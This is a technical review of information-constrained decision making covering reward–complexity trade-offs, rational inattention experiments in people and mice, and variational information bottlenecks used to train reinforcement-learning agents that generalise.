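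No agent can earn more reward than the curve allows for the information it uses. An agent below the curve could earn more with the same information, or earn the same reward with less. Psychologists have compared people's choices with the curve. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) goes further and describes the economic decision-maker, the deep network and the reinforcement learner as "one object at different budgets". But the shared equations imply only that all three have the same upper limit, provided they face the same situations and rewards.

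The curve also shows only averages, which hide large differences between situations. At λ = 0.25 the agent in the example uses 0.27 bits in the common situation and 1.87 in the rare one. The second figure exceeds one bit, even though there are only two actions, because the agent has to overcome a default that favours the wrong action. A connection that carries at most half a bit per decision, with no way to save capacity for later, could not support this policy. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, note that the theorems linking information to codes hold for very long runs. They suggest meeting this condition by repeating the task indefinitely or by pooling the capacity of many decision processes that run in parallel.

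### Treating different situations as one

The solution for π(a|s) depends on the situation only through its rewards. If each action earns the same reward in two situations, the policy gives it the same probability in both, for any penalty on information above zero. In this sense, the agent forms an abstraction by treating different situations as one. For example, the optimal policy ignores the shape of the clouds if rewards never depend on it.

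Without a penalty on information, an agent needs even less detail. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) shows that the agent loses no reward if its summary doesn't distinguish between situations that share a best action. When the penalty is moderate, the stakes matter too. Braking may be right for both a pedestrian and a cardboard box, but a car with limited information brakes more reliably for the pedestrian.

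As the penalty for using information grows, the agent also merges situations with different best actions. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) had already presented abstraction as a way to process information efficiently. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this merging with a shop that sees which of thirteen items a customer has bought and recommends something else. The ideal recommendation for each purchase, such as a sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3. The best-selling item in the same category (such as computers) is worth 2.2, and the best-selling item in the wider category (such as electronics) is worth 1.6.

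When information must add at least 0.77 in value per nat, or 0.53 per bit, to be worth using, the optimal policy recommends the category's best-seller for most purchases. If all purchases are equally common, recommending by wider category takes 1.00 bits, by category 1.99 and by exact purchase 3.70. Moving from wider categories to categories adds 0.6 in value for 0.99 bits, or 0.61 per bit, which is above the 0.53 threshold. Moving on to exact purchases adds 0.8 for 1.71 bits, or 0.47 per bit, which is below it.

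When Genewein and colleagues gradually reduced the penalty on information, the policy changed in jumps. Over a range of penalties, the shop kept the same set of recommendations and chose among them less randomly as the penalty fell. Then it switched to a more specific set. The policy groups purchases according to the rewards, regardless of whether the purchases resemble each other.

However, they depend on which actions are available. The designers included each category's best-seller among the possible recommendations and set its value, so the agent only had to find the right level in an existing hierarchy. With only the thirteen ideal recommendations, each worthless for any purchase but its own, the agent could save information only by serving some customers badly.

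A second example adds a limit on perception. An animal meets others of nine sizes, three each of small, medium and large. It can hunt the small and medium ones but must flee from the large ones, and certain small animals require specific hunting patterns. One penalty applies to the information passing from the world to the animal's percept, and another to the information passing from the percept to its action.

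With low penalties on both perceptual and action information, the optimal percept used about two bits. It distinguished the small animals from each other and the medium group from the large group, but ignored size differences within those two groups. When Genewein and colleagues raised the penalty on action information tenfold, the predator hunted small and medium prey in the same way, and its percept no longer distinguished them. When they raised the penalty on perceptual information instead, the percept mainly separated large animals from all others.

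For comparison, Genewein and colleagues gave another animal a conventional sensor that measures size with some random error. When perceptual information was heavily penalised, the optimised percept led to a higher expected utility than this sensor at the same number of bits, although they have no proof that their two-stage calculation finds the true optimum. An efficient sensor therefore leaves out some details of the world, and which ones it can leave out depends on what the animal is able to do.

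Policy complexity can also fail to reflect similarities between actions. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is on the ground and the left leg when the right is. If the two positions are equally common, choosing the correct leg takes one bit of information per step, although the walker is always doing the same thing. Rosas therefore compresses states and actions together, so that both movements can count as one abstract action. The method starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the remaining learning error is as small as the error caused by the abstraction. On small control problems, it came close to optimal performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

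### Sequences of decisions

In a Markov decision process, unlike the cases so far, the agent's actions affect which situations it meets. After taking action a in state s, the agent receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). It maximises the sum of its rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The value V(s) is the expected sum from state s onwards. In Richard Bellman's equation, V(s) equals the reward for the best action plus γ times the average value of the states that follow.

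With a fixed default q(a|s), the information penalty fits easily into this equation:

V(s) = λ log Σ_a q(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)] / λ)

In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) prove that repeatedly applying a more general version of the equation always leads to the same solution, whatever the starting values.

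The proof does not apply to an agent whose default is its own average behaviour. That average depends on how often the agent visits each state, which depends on the policy. The best action in one state also depends, through the default, on what the agent does in all the others, so one cannot update the states separately. Leibfried and Grau-Moya address the first difficulty by fixing the state frequencies in advance when they compute the default. Their convergence proof covers the Blahut–Arimoto rounds for a given set of values, but not the full procedure, which updates values and policy together.

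*Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) lets the state frequencies depend on the policy. Its algorithm alternates between a forward pass through time, which computes how often the agent reaches each state, and a backward pass, which computes values and a better policy. With a single time step, it reduces to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Any policy it converges to satisfies the paper's optimality conditions, but this does not guarantee that it will reach the best policy from every starting point.

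Tishby and Polani's version adds up information over the whole future. They call this total the information-to-go, and each step contributes

log[P(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] + log[π(a′|s′)/p̂(a′)]

where p̂ stands for the default probabilities of states and actions. The second term is the agent's own contribution, the information in its next choice. The first measures how strongly the environment responded to the last one. Their total therefore describes the agent and its environment together, and one would have to drop the first term to measure the agent's effort alone.

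One test of the method used a small maze where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. When the penalty on using information is high, the agent wanders almost at random and takes a long time to arrive. As the penalty falls, its route becomes shorter and more definite. Even when the penalty approaches zero, the method differs from ordinary planning because it selects the policy that needs the least information among equally good ones. The calculation converged for every positive penalty tested, but there was no proof that it always would.

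An agent making a sequence of decisions can also save information by choosing where to go. Suppose a mountain path takes five steps and requires one bit of information at each, while a broad road takes seven steps and requires none. If the penalty for each step is 1, the path is better when the penalty per bit is below 0.4, and the road is better above that. In work by van Dijk and Polani, an agent plans ahead in this way to reduce the information it will need later without giving up performance. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine apply the same idea to neural policies in *Robust Predictable Control*.

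### An information penalty in a learning rule

These methods assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) studies an agent that must learn from experience. It starts from SARSA, a standard learning rule in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the long-run reward for each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves this estimate a little towards the reward it just received plus γ times the estimate for its next state and action.

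Wu and Sims change only the reward, which becomes

r(s,a) − λ [log π(a|s) − log p(a)]

An action gets a penalty if the agent takes it more often in the current state than it does on average, and a bonus if less often. The default p(a) is a running average of the agent's own recent actions, so nobody has to specify how often each state occurs.

The rule does not quite reach the optimum. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where τ is a separate setting for randomness. Write G(s,a) for the expected reward of an action, including everything that follows from it. Once the estimates have settled, inserting the penalised reward into the choice rule gives

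π(a|s) ∝ p(a)^(λ/(λ+τ)) exp(G(s,a)/(λ+τ))

where the optimal form would be p(a) exp(G(s,a)/λ). The two agree only when τ is small compared with λ. Some of the reward that the agent loses may therefore be due to this extra randomness and not to the information limit.

Wu and Sims used two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, on an 8 × 8 grid, reaching the goal earns 10, falling into a hole costs 10 and each step costs 1. In Cliff Walking, on a 4 × 12 grid, each step costs 1 and stepping off the cliff costs 100. They varied λ between 0 and 5, trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, tested it for another 100 and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. In both worlds, agents with simpler policies earned less. Under a strong penalty, behaviour in most of the grid came close to the default, but it remained specific near the holes and the goal and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a wrong move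 loses the most. (Wu and Sims also treat the divergence from the default as a prediction of reaction time, which they have not yet compared with human data.)

For a second experiment, Wu and Sims made 20 versions of each world. The versions of Frozen Lake had different holes, and those of Cliff Walking had three monsters in different places. Each agent trained in all 20 versions in turn, for 100 episodes each. They repeated this for 51 values of λ, with 50 seeds for each. They measured the drop in reward after each change as the average over the last 20 episodes in the old version minus the average over the first 20 in the new one.

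When the world changed, reward dropped clearly for agents with little or no penalty. The drops shrank towards zero as the penalty λ rose, and at high values reward increased after a change. Wu and Sims attribute that increase to slow learning, since these agents were still improving when the world changed. In both worlds, reward over the last 20 episodes of each version fell steadily as λ rose.

A smaller drop in reward after the environment changes is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because an agent that earned less before the change has less to lose. If one agent's reward falls from 8 to 3 and another's stays at 1, the first has the larger drop but still earns more right after the change. Showing that a penalty helps in a new environment requires comparing the agents' actual rewards in the first episodes after the change.

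The agents in these experiments also see only their own location. They cannot see that a hole or a monster has moved, so no policy could avoid the new dangers before meeting them. The penalty makes the agents' habits less specific to each location, which limits the damage when a habit becomes wrong. It cannot help by removing a misleading cue, because the only input is the location, which the agent needs in every version of the world.

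## Do people behave like information-limited agents?

No agent can earn more than the reward–complexity curve allows, so one test of the theory is how far below the curve people fall. For an undergraduate thesis, *A Study on Information-Efficient Inference in Human Decision-Making*, Li (2025) showed people five shapes at a time and asked which of two equally likely hidden states had produced them. Li measured how many bits their guesses carried about the shapes and how many about the hidden state, the two quantities that the information bottleneck trades off. For 53 of 60 people, the best result possible with the information they used was within the margin of error.

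Performing close to the limit is weaker evidence that people try to save information than it seems, because random errors can produce the same result. Suppose a driver always knows whether to brake, but their foot slips one time in ten, whether the road is clear or a pedestrian is ahead. If the two situations are equally common, the driver is right 90% of the time with 0.53 bits, and no policy with 0.53 bits does better, even though the driver isn't trying to save information. In Li's simulations with the shapes, an ideal guesser with the right kind of random noise also falls almost exactly on the limit.

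The theory makes a more distinctive prediction when some actions are right more often than others. The optimal policy multiplies exp(r/λ) by p(a), the overall share of each action, so a limited agent's mistakes, unlike random slips, should be biased towards the actions it takes most often.

### A pull towards frequent actions

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tested this prediction on 200 people recruited online. Each of the three tasks had three images and three keys, and people learned by trial and error which key earned a point for which image. The effects below are in Cohen's d, the average difference between two conditions divided by its spread across people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

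In the first task, one image appeared on 60% of trials and the other two on 20% each. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they tended to press the key that was right for the common one, although both wrong keys earned equally little. The preference was small (0.25 for one rare image and 0.15 for the other) and absent when all images were equally common. People also earned more than they did with equally common images (0.34) while using about as many bits.

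In the second task, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had a second correct key. On those two images, people preferred the shared key to the equally good alternative (0.31 and 0.34). Their policies were slightly simpler (0.20) and earned much more (0.89) than in a version without a shared key.

The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. Pressing the shared key every time earns the maximum reward in the second task and requires no information, so it is the optimal policy for any positive penalty on information. Most people's choices still depended on the image. They may have needed time to discover that one key was enough, since each image appeared only 30 times. Lai and Gershman also report that most participants fell below the curve, and they note that motor habits or the effects of previous trials may add to the image's influence.

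The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity and reward both fell (0.50 and 0.49). People pressed the most common key more often on the image for which it was wrong (0.32), while the comparable mistakes on the other two images hardly changed. Extra random slips would have raised all of these mistakes, so this result is harder to explain without a bias towards frequent actions.

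The evidence on memory load is weaker. Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned different numbers of images. The pull appeared at every number, but it grew only slightly as the number rose, and perhaps not steadily.

People who used many bits of information in one task tended to use many in the others, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. That could reflect a fixed personal capacity or how much effort each person chose to make.

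In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) used a larger set of actions. They also told people the right answers beforehand, which makes slow learning a less likely explanation. Their 75 participants saw one of six images and chose among seven keys. Each image had one right key, which earned 1, and five wrong ones, which lost 0.18. The seventh, a safe key, always earned 0.2. People had half a second, one second or two seconds to respond.

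An information-limited agent in this task presses only the safe key once the penalty on information exceeds about 0.5 per bit. Shorter deadlines moved people in that direction. They pressed the safe key more often, used fewer different keys, had simpler policies and earned less. Liu and Gershman suggest that people first narrow down the keys they consider and then work out a policy for using them. The choices of someone who uses only three keys can carry at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, about the image, compared with 2.58 bits for someone who gets all six images right. The number of keys people used had a correlation of 0.67 with their policy complexity.

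Thirteen of the 75 participants behaved in a way the theory does not predict. They used six or seven keys, showed little sign of distinguishing the images, and earned less than the 0.2 that the safe key always gave. Pressing the six other keys at random earns 0.017 on average. Liu and Gershman suspect that these people had a poor grasp of what each key was worth, which would be a failure of memory or learning that policy complexity does not measure.

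### Dopamine in mice

If animals learn under an information penalty, one might find the penalty in the brain's learning signals. Dopamine neurons respond when a reward is larger than expected, and neuroscientists commonly model the response as r − V, the reward received minus the reward expected. Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, asked whether it looks more like

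r − V − λ log[π(a|s)/p(a)]

The last term is the information penalty from Wu and Sims's learning rule.

Gershman and Lak reanalysed recordings from five mice over 55 sessions. The mice saw a striped pattern of varying contrast on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report the side. Correct answers earned water, and in each block of trials one side earned twice as much as the other. The mice came close to the reward–complexity curve, with a median shortfall of 3.1%. Their dopamine responses were larger after more water, smaller when the chosen action was worth more on average, and smaller when the information penalty was high. The statistical evidence for the last two effects was about equally strong.

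Surprise could also explain this result. A mouse that has seen a faint pattern is less sure of its answer, so the water should surprise it more. The information penalty is also low on these trials, because the mouse's choices depend less on what it sees. Gershman and Lak controlled for the average reward of the chosen action given the pattern, but that average may miss the mouse's doubt, because a correct answer earns the same water however faint the pattern is. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes how common an action is overall without changing how sure the mouse is.

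### Rational inattention in economics

Economists study the same objective under the name rational inattention. The economist Christopher Sims introduced mutual information as a measure of attention in 2003. (The psychologist Chris R. Sims, mentioned below, is a different person.) In these models, a person first chooses what to find out about the situation, then acts. When the cost of information is proportional to mutual information, which economists call a Shannon cost, the person does best to learn only what affects the action, so the problem reduces to maximising E[r] − λ I(S;A).

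Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that rationally inattentive people choose according to a modified logit model. The logit is the standard economic model of choice among a few options, and it makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(value/λ). For a rationally inattentive person, the probability is instead proportional to p(a) exp(value/λ), where p(a) depends on what the person believed before looking. If those beliefs favour no option, p(a) is the same for every option and the result is an ordinary logit.

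Suppose a commuter does not know whether the car or the bus will be faster today, and the bus company adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. On a day when all three are equally fast, an ordinary logit model assigns each a probability of one third, so the commuter takes a bus two thirds of the time. A rationally inattentive commuter still takes the car half the time, because the two buses split the original bus's share.

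Adding an option can make an existing one more popular. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested a thought experiment of Matějka and McKay's in the laboratory with 28 people. A screen showed 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability. Participants had no time limit and could count the balls. Option A paid 50 points in either case, and each point was a 1% chance of winning $20. In one version, option B paid 40 points for 49 red balls and 55 for 51. Checking the balls gains little, and an agent for whom information costs 20 points per nat should always take A without looking.

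Dean and Neligh then added option C, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51, so it now mattered how many red balls were on the screen. The same agent should now look closely and choose B 94% of the time when there are 51 red balls. Across all versions of the test, people chose B on 28% of the trials with 51 red balls before C was added and on 56% after. Models in which people receive a fixed amount of noisy information, or in which their tastes vary at random, do not allow an added option to make people choose an existing one more often.

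### How attention responds to pay

Evidence that people adjust their attention does not establish what attention costs them. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) gives a test of whether any cost of information could explain a person's choices. Dean and Neligh applied such a test to 52 people who had to say whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. A person passes here if they choose each answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and do not become less accurate as the reward rises. About four in five people showed no significant violation of these conditions.

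A Shannon cost with a fixed λ predicts much more than that. The odds of a right answer should be exp(reward/λ), so multiplying the reward by 19 should raise the odds to the 19th power. When a right answer earned 5 points, people were right 67% of the time, which implies a λ of about 7 points per nat. With that λ, when a right answer earned 95 points, they should have made about one mistake in 700,000 answers. They were right 75% of the time, which implies a λ of about 86.

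Averages exaggerate the mismatch, because a group that includes both people who count carefully and people who never look will seem to respond weakly to pay. Dean and Neligh therefore compared each person's accuracy at different levels of pay. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than a fixed trade-off between pay and information predicts, and 8 showed a stronger one.

A fixed capacity, as in Sims's 2003 model, has the opposite problem. It predicts that people who already use all their capacity will not improve when the pay rises, but people did improve. Dean and Neligh got a much better fit by penalizing mutual information raised to a power, which they estimated at 4.2. That estimate falls between a power of 1, which penalizes every bit equally, and a very high power, which acts almost like a fixed capacity because the penalty is negligible up to some amount of information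 and prohibitive beyond it.

This result is compatible with the reward–complexity curve, because any penalty that depends only on the number of bits, and rises with it, leads an agent to a policy on the curve. But the result contradicts the idea that a person has the same penalty per bit whatever the stakes. An estimate of λ from a task with small rewards would badly overstate how carefully the same person behaves when the rewards are large.

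Another experiment, with 54 people, varied how likely each number of red balls was. A Shannon cost predicts a sharp cut-off, like the one that appeared with the common and the rare situation. Someone who is right 70% of the time at even odds should stop looking once one answer has a prior probability above 70%, because always giving that answer does at least as well without any looking. Between 27% and 35% of the people who should have stopped gave the likelier answer every time, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. The difference between the groups fits the prediction, but most people who should have stopped looking kept doing so.

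### Situations that look alike

A more basic problem with the Shannon cost is that it ignores how similar situations look. The optimal policy under this cost depends on a situation only through its rewards, which makes it a poor model of perception. Dean and Neligh paid 23 people $10 for correctly saying whether a screen had more than 50 red balls. In one condition, the number ranged from 41 to 60. The reward was the same for 51 balls as for 60, so a Shannon cost predicts equal accuracy for both. But people made more mistakes near 50, and their accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball further away.

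These mistakes put people below the reward–complexity curve. Suppose half the cases are close and half are clear, and someone is right 60% of the time in the close cases and always right in the clear ones. Their overall accuracy is 80%, and they use 0.51 bits. Being right 80% of the time in every case would take only 0.28 bits, and 0.51 bits would be enough for 89% accuracy. By the Shannon measure, people waste information on cases that are already clear. An obvious objection is that the clear cases are easy, so a measure that counts this as waste does not capture difficulty correctly.

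The economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed an information cost that depends on how similar situations are. It groups situations into overlapping neighbourhoods, measures the information a person gains within each, and adds up the results, weighting each neighbourhood separately. Dean and Neligh used one neighbourhood for all the numbers and another for each adjacent pair, such as 50 and 51. Distinguishing 50 from 51 therefore adds a cost that distinguishing 41 from 60 does not, because 41 and 60 share only the large neighbourhood. As a result, a policy that switches abruptly at 50 has a higher cost than one that changes gradually.

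Dean and Neligh compared the costs by the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower:

| Cost of information | Pay experiment | Similarity experiment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 379 | 485 | 1689 |
| Shannon with neighbourhoods | 379 | 326 | 1690 |
| Neighbourhoods, information raised to a power | 55 | 334 | 670 |
| Neighbourhoods, generalised entropy | 56 | 334 | 647 |

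Generalised entropy replaces Shannon's formula with a family of formulas that has one more parameter. Neighbourhoods fix the similarity problem but don't explain the response to pay, so fitting both experiments requires two changes to the original cost. Dean and Neligh kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2023. The model that fits better is less general, because someone has to specify which situations are neighbours, whereas a Shannon cost requires only the rewards and the frequencies of the situations.

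The same difficulty appears in the mouse data. The mice earned as much water for a faint pattern as for a clear one, so a Shannon cost alone would make them equally accurate on both. To fit their actual choices, Gershman and Lak had to blend the values of patterns with similar contrast.

Similarity can also enter through the reward. In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, Chris R. Sims considers a bird that eats a poisonous butterfly and afterwards avoids others like it. Psychologists have long held that such generalisation falls off exponentially with the perceived distance between two things. Sims derives this from efficient coding, the principle that a perceiver makes the best use of a limited number of bits. The optimal policy already contains an exponential factor, exp(r/λ). If mistaking one butterfly for another does more harm the less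 alike they are, and harm counts as negative reward, this factor makes confusions between dissimilar butterflies exponentially rarer than confusions between similar ones. But this explanation works only when confusing less similar things does more harm. In the task with the red balls, mistaking 60 for a number below 50 lost no more money than mistaking 51 for one, yet people made the first mistake less often.

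Information-limited learners should also treat situations that lead to the same outcomes as a single situation. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* gives the example of two cafeterias with the same caterer. Someone who notices this has less to remember, and after one good salad in the first cafeteria can expect the same in the second. But learners in the odour task generalised little in this way, so learners do not always find such shortcuts, even when they would have less to remember.

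### When ignoring information helps

All these models assume that more information would improve people's choices if it took no effort to get and use. Gerd Gigerenzer and the cognitive scientist Henry Brighton dispute this. They argue that even when using all the evidence takes no effort, people who ignore some of it can be more accurate, because everyone has to learn from limited experience how much each cue matters.

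Suppose a cue shifts some quantity up or down by 0.2, and other influences add random noise with a variance of 1. Someone who ignores the cue adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average squared error of their predictions. Someone who estimates the cue's effect from n past cases adds 1/n, because the estimate picks up some of the noise. With 10 past cases that is 0.10, so ignoring the cue is better. With more than 25 cases, 1/n is below 0.04 and using the cue is better. Statisticians call the error from ignoring the cue "bias" and the error from a noisy estimate "variance".

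This argument compares ignoring a cue with taking its estimated effect at face value, but a person could also shrink the estimate. With 10 cases, shrinking it to two sevenths of its size adds only 0.029 to the error, less than either of the other choices. So the cue does contain useful information, but using it well, unlike ignoring it, requires a sense of how strong such cues usually are, which people may lack.

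People might ignore weak cues because their capacity is limited, or because doing so protects them from unreliable estimates of how much each cue matters. Observing that they ignore weak cues therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. An experimenter could give people with little experience plenty of time, good pay and written notes, and, if they start using more cues, measure how their accuracy on new cases changes. It should rise if limited capacity was holding them back and fall if ignoring the cues was protecting them from bad estimates. An experimenter could also tell people exactly how much each cue matters. People who had ignored weak cues to avoid bad estimates should then begin to use them, while people short of capacity should still ignore many of them.

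Li's experiments partly provide such a test. When people could view the shapes for 1.75 seconds instead of 0.75, they used more information and predicted the hidden state better. The same happened when Li paid them about a quarter of a cent for each correct guess instead of nothing. We would expect both results if people have limited capacity or avoid effort. But everyone had completed 200 practice trials with only four kinds of shape, so the results are weak evidence about people with little experience, for whom Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument is strongest.

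In another version of the task, two of the shapes were strong evidence, changing the odds by a factor of about 14, and two were weak, changing them by a factor of about 1.5. Of 30 people, 15 predicted nearly as well as possible with the information they used. Another 11 performed as if they gave every shape the same weight. A limit on bits cannot by itself account for these 11, because they could have predicted better with the same number of bits.

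## Training neural policies under an information limit

The designer of a neural network can build in an information limit, whereas psychologists have to infer a person's limit from behaviour. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can't be used with camera images, because it requires the reward of every action in every possible situation. Most information-limited networks use the variational information bottleneck, which Alexander Alemi and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2017. It adds noise inside the network and replaces the mutual information with an upper bound that is easy to compute.

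### The variational bound

The method splits the policy into an encoder, which turns the situation s into a short list of numbers called the code z, and a decoder, which turns the code into action probabilities. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network samples the number from that normal distribution. This noise limits how much information about the situation reaches the decoder, because the decoder often cannot distinguish two situations whose means are close together compared with the noise.

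Since the decoder sees nothing but the code, the actions cannot carry more information about the situation than the code does, so I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z). The information in the code is an average KL divergence:

I(S;Z) = Σ_s p(s) D(p(z|s)‖p(z))

The encoder supplies p(z|s), the distribution of codes for one situation. The difficulty is p(z), the distribution of codes over all situations, which nobody can compute exactly without running the encoder on every possible image. The variational method puts a reference distribution q(z) in its place, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The algebra that gave the best default behaviour also shows what this replacement does:

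Σ_s p(s) D(p(z|s)‖q(z)) = I(S;Z) + D(p(z)‖q(z))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is at least as large as the true information. Putting the two inequalities together gives

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;Z) ≤ Σ_s p(s) D(p(z|s)‖q(z))

Training then maximises the expected reward minus λ times the quantity on the right. Because that quantity is never smaller than I(S;A), an agent's score on this objective is never higher than its value of E[r] − λ I(S;A).

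With a standard normal reference, each number in the code adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. This is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, because the number is then pure noise whatever the situation. It grows as the encoder moves μ away from 0 or reduces σ below 1.

The car that meets a pedestrian half the time can use a single number as its code. The encoder uses a mean of 1 for a pedestrian and −1 for a clear road, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the decoder brakes whenever the number is positive. The car is right 97.7% of the time. Its actions carry 0.84 bits about the road, its code carries 0.91 bits, and the bound is 1.18 bits. The code carries more than the actions because it also reflects the strength of the evidence, so 1.5 is stronger evidence of a pedestrian than 0.1. The bound is 0.27 bits above the code's information because the reference distribution has a single peak at 0, while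 the codes cluster around 1 and −1.

Designers can reduce this last gap by training the reference along with the network, so that q(z) moves towards the actual distribution of codes. The gap disappears when the two are equal.

Training the encoder requires knowing how a small change in its weights would change the code, which is difficult when the code is random. The standard solution is to draw ε from a standard normal distribution and set z = μ + σε. The randomness then comes from outside the network, and μ and σ depend smoothly on the weights. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) still uses the same upper bound, together with a lower bound on how much useful information the code keeps.

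### Limiting each observation

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, put the bottleneck into an actor-critic agent. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic estimated. Early in training, the agent has seen little beyond its starting position, and a network trained on so little data easily picks up patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Igl and colleagues hoped that limiting information would steer the network towards more general features.

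Writing adv(s,a) for the advantage, the agent minimises

−E[adv(s,a) log π(a|z)] + c₁ (critic's error) − c₂ H(π(·|z)) + λ E[D(p(z|s)‖q(z))]

The advantage term makes actions that turned out well more likely. The entropy H, weighted by a constant c₂, keeps the agent trying different actions. The KL divergence is the variational bound with a standard normal reference. Igl and colleagues derive this loss by treating the advantages as weights that turn the agent's experience into a probability distribution. This derivation is not strictly valid, because advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy. But adding the bound to ordinary policy learning gives the same loss, provided we ignore how actions affect the information the agent will need later.

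Noise does more harm in a game than in a classifier, because one bad action can end the episode and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Igl and colleagues therefore use a method they call selective noise injection. They switch the noise off for the critic and while the agent plays, using the mean μ as the code, and compute half of each policy update with noisy codes and half without noise.

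The first test of the bottleneck was an artificial classification problem. Each input was a list of 100 numbers containing two patterns, each of which identified one of five classes. One pattern spanned the whole list and changed between training and test. The other was 20 numbers long, appeared at one of three positions, and stayed the same. Every network fitted the training data perfectly, so errors on the test data showed how far it relied on the pattern that changed. The bottleneck did better than weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), especially with little data. Noise aside, both patterns identify the class completely, so a penalty on bits alone does not favor the shorter one, and the advantage must come from how the network learns under the penalty.

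In a grid world with one to three connected rooms, a program generated a new layout for every episode. There was no separate test set, but the agent rarely saw the same situation twice and had to generalise to learn at all. With the bottleneck and selective noise, it reached the goal in 43% of layouts with two rooms and 21% of those with three. The agents without a bottleneck all reached it in less than 3% of layouts with two rooms and none of those with three.

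Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of Coinrun, a platform game, and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. Their baseline used weight decay and covered random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Adding dropout or batch normalisation (which rescales signals inside the network) lowered its score on new levels, while adding the bottleneck with selective noise clearly raised it, though they averaged over only three runs. Without weight decay and the rectangles, the bottleneck did not prevent overfitting. The agent learned quickly, then got worse on new levels as training went on.

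The best values of λ in these experiments were 10⁻⁴ in Coinrun and 10⁻⁶ in the grid world. At 10⁻⁶ per nat, an agent would give up at most 0.001 units of reward to use 1,000 fewer nats of information. A penalty this small discourages only the use of information that barely helps the agent earn reward in training.

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to train with higher penalties. A high λ from the start can outweigh everything an untrained agent learns from its rewards, so they began with a noiseless encoder and raised λ gradually. This let the agent learn the task first and discard information afterwards.

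In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. During training, the pole's length ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 and the cart's push force from 7 to 13. An ordinary agent failed with pole lengths outside that range. The agent with an information bottleneck scored above 195 out of 200 even with a pole length of 6.8 and a force of 160. In another test, with a simulated running robot whose body density changed, both agents got worse outside the training range, but the bottleneck helped considerably when the body was lighter than in training.

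This success may be partly due to Lu and colleagues' assumption that the agent receives the physical parameters as input. An input that hardly varies in training gives the agent little useful information, so the penalty encourages the encoder to ignore it. An encoder that ignores the pole's length cannot react wildly to a length 13 times larger than usual.

The benefit also depended heavily on λ. As λ rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, the agent handled more of the 20 unseen combinations of length and force well, but the number dropped sharply at higher values. It would be hard to choose a useful λ from the training conditions alone.

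### Limiting information about the goal

A designer can also leave the agent's view of its surroundings alone and penalise only what it uses about its goal. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, maximise

E[r] − λ I(A;G|S)

where G is the goal for the current episode, such as the location of a reward. The information term is the average KL divergence between π(a|s,g), the policy for a particular goal, and π₀(a|s), the agent's average behaviour in the same state over all goals. This makes π₀ a default in the sense of the earlier sections, except that it may depend on the state. The agent can have elaborate habits without any penalty, provided they serve every goal.

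In a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm, an agent walking up the stem needs no information about the goal, because it should go forward whichever arm holds the reward. At the junction, it needs one bit to choose the correct arm. Goyal and colleagues call places like the junction decision states. A commuter driving to an unusual destination reaches a decision state at the crossroads where the route leaves the usual way to work.

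The network's encoder receives the state and the goal, and its decoder receives the code together with the state itself. The bound has the same form as before:

I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S) ≤ E[D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z))]

Learning changes the agent in two ways. It adjusts the encoder to use less information about the goal in the current state, and it subtracts the penalty from the reward, so that the agent also prefers to visit states where the goal matters less. (The published formula for the modified reward adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which contradicts the objective it comes from.)

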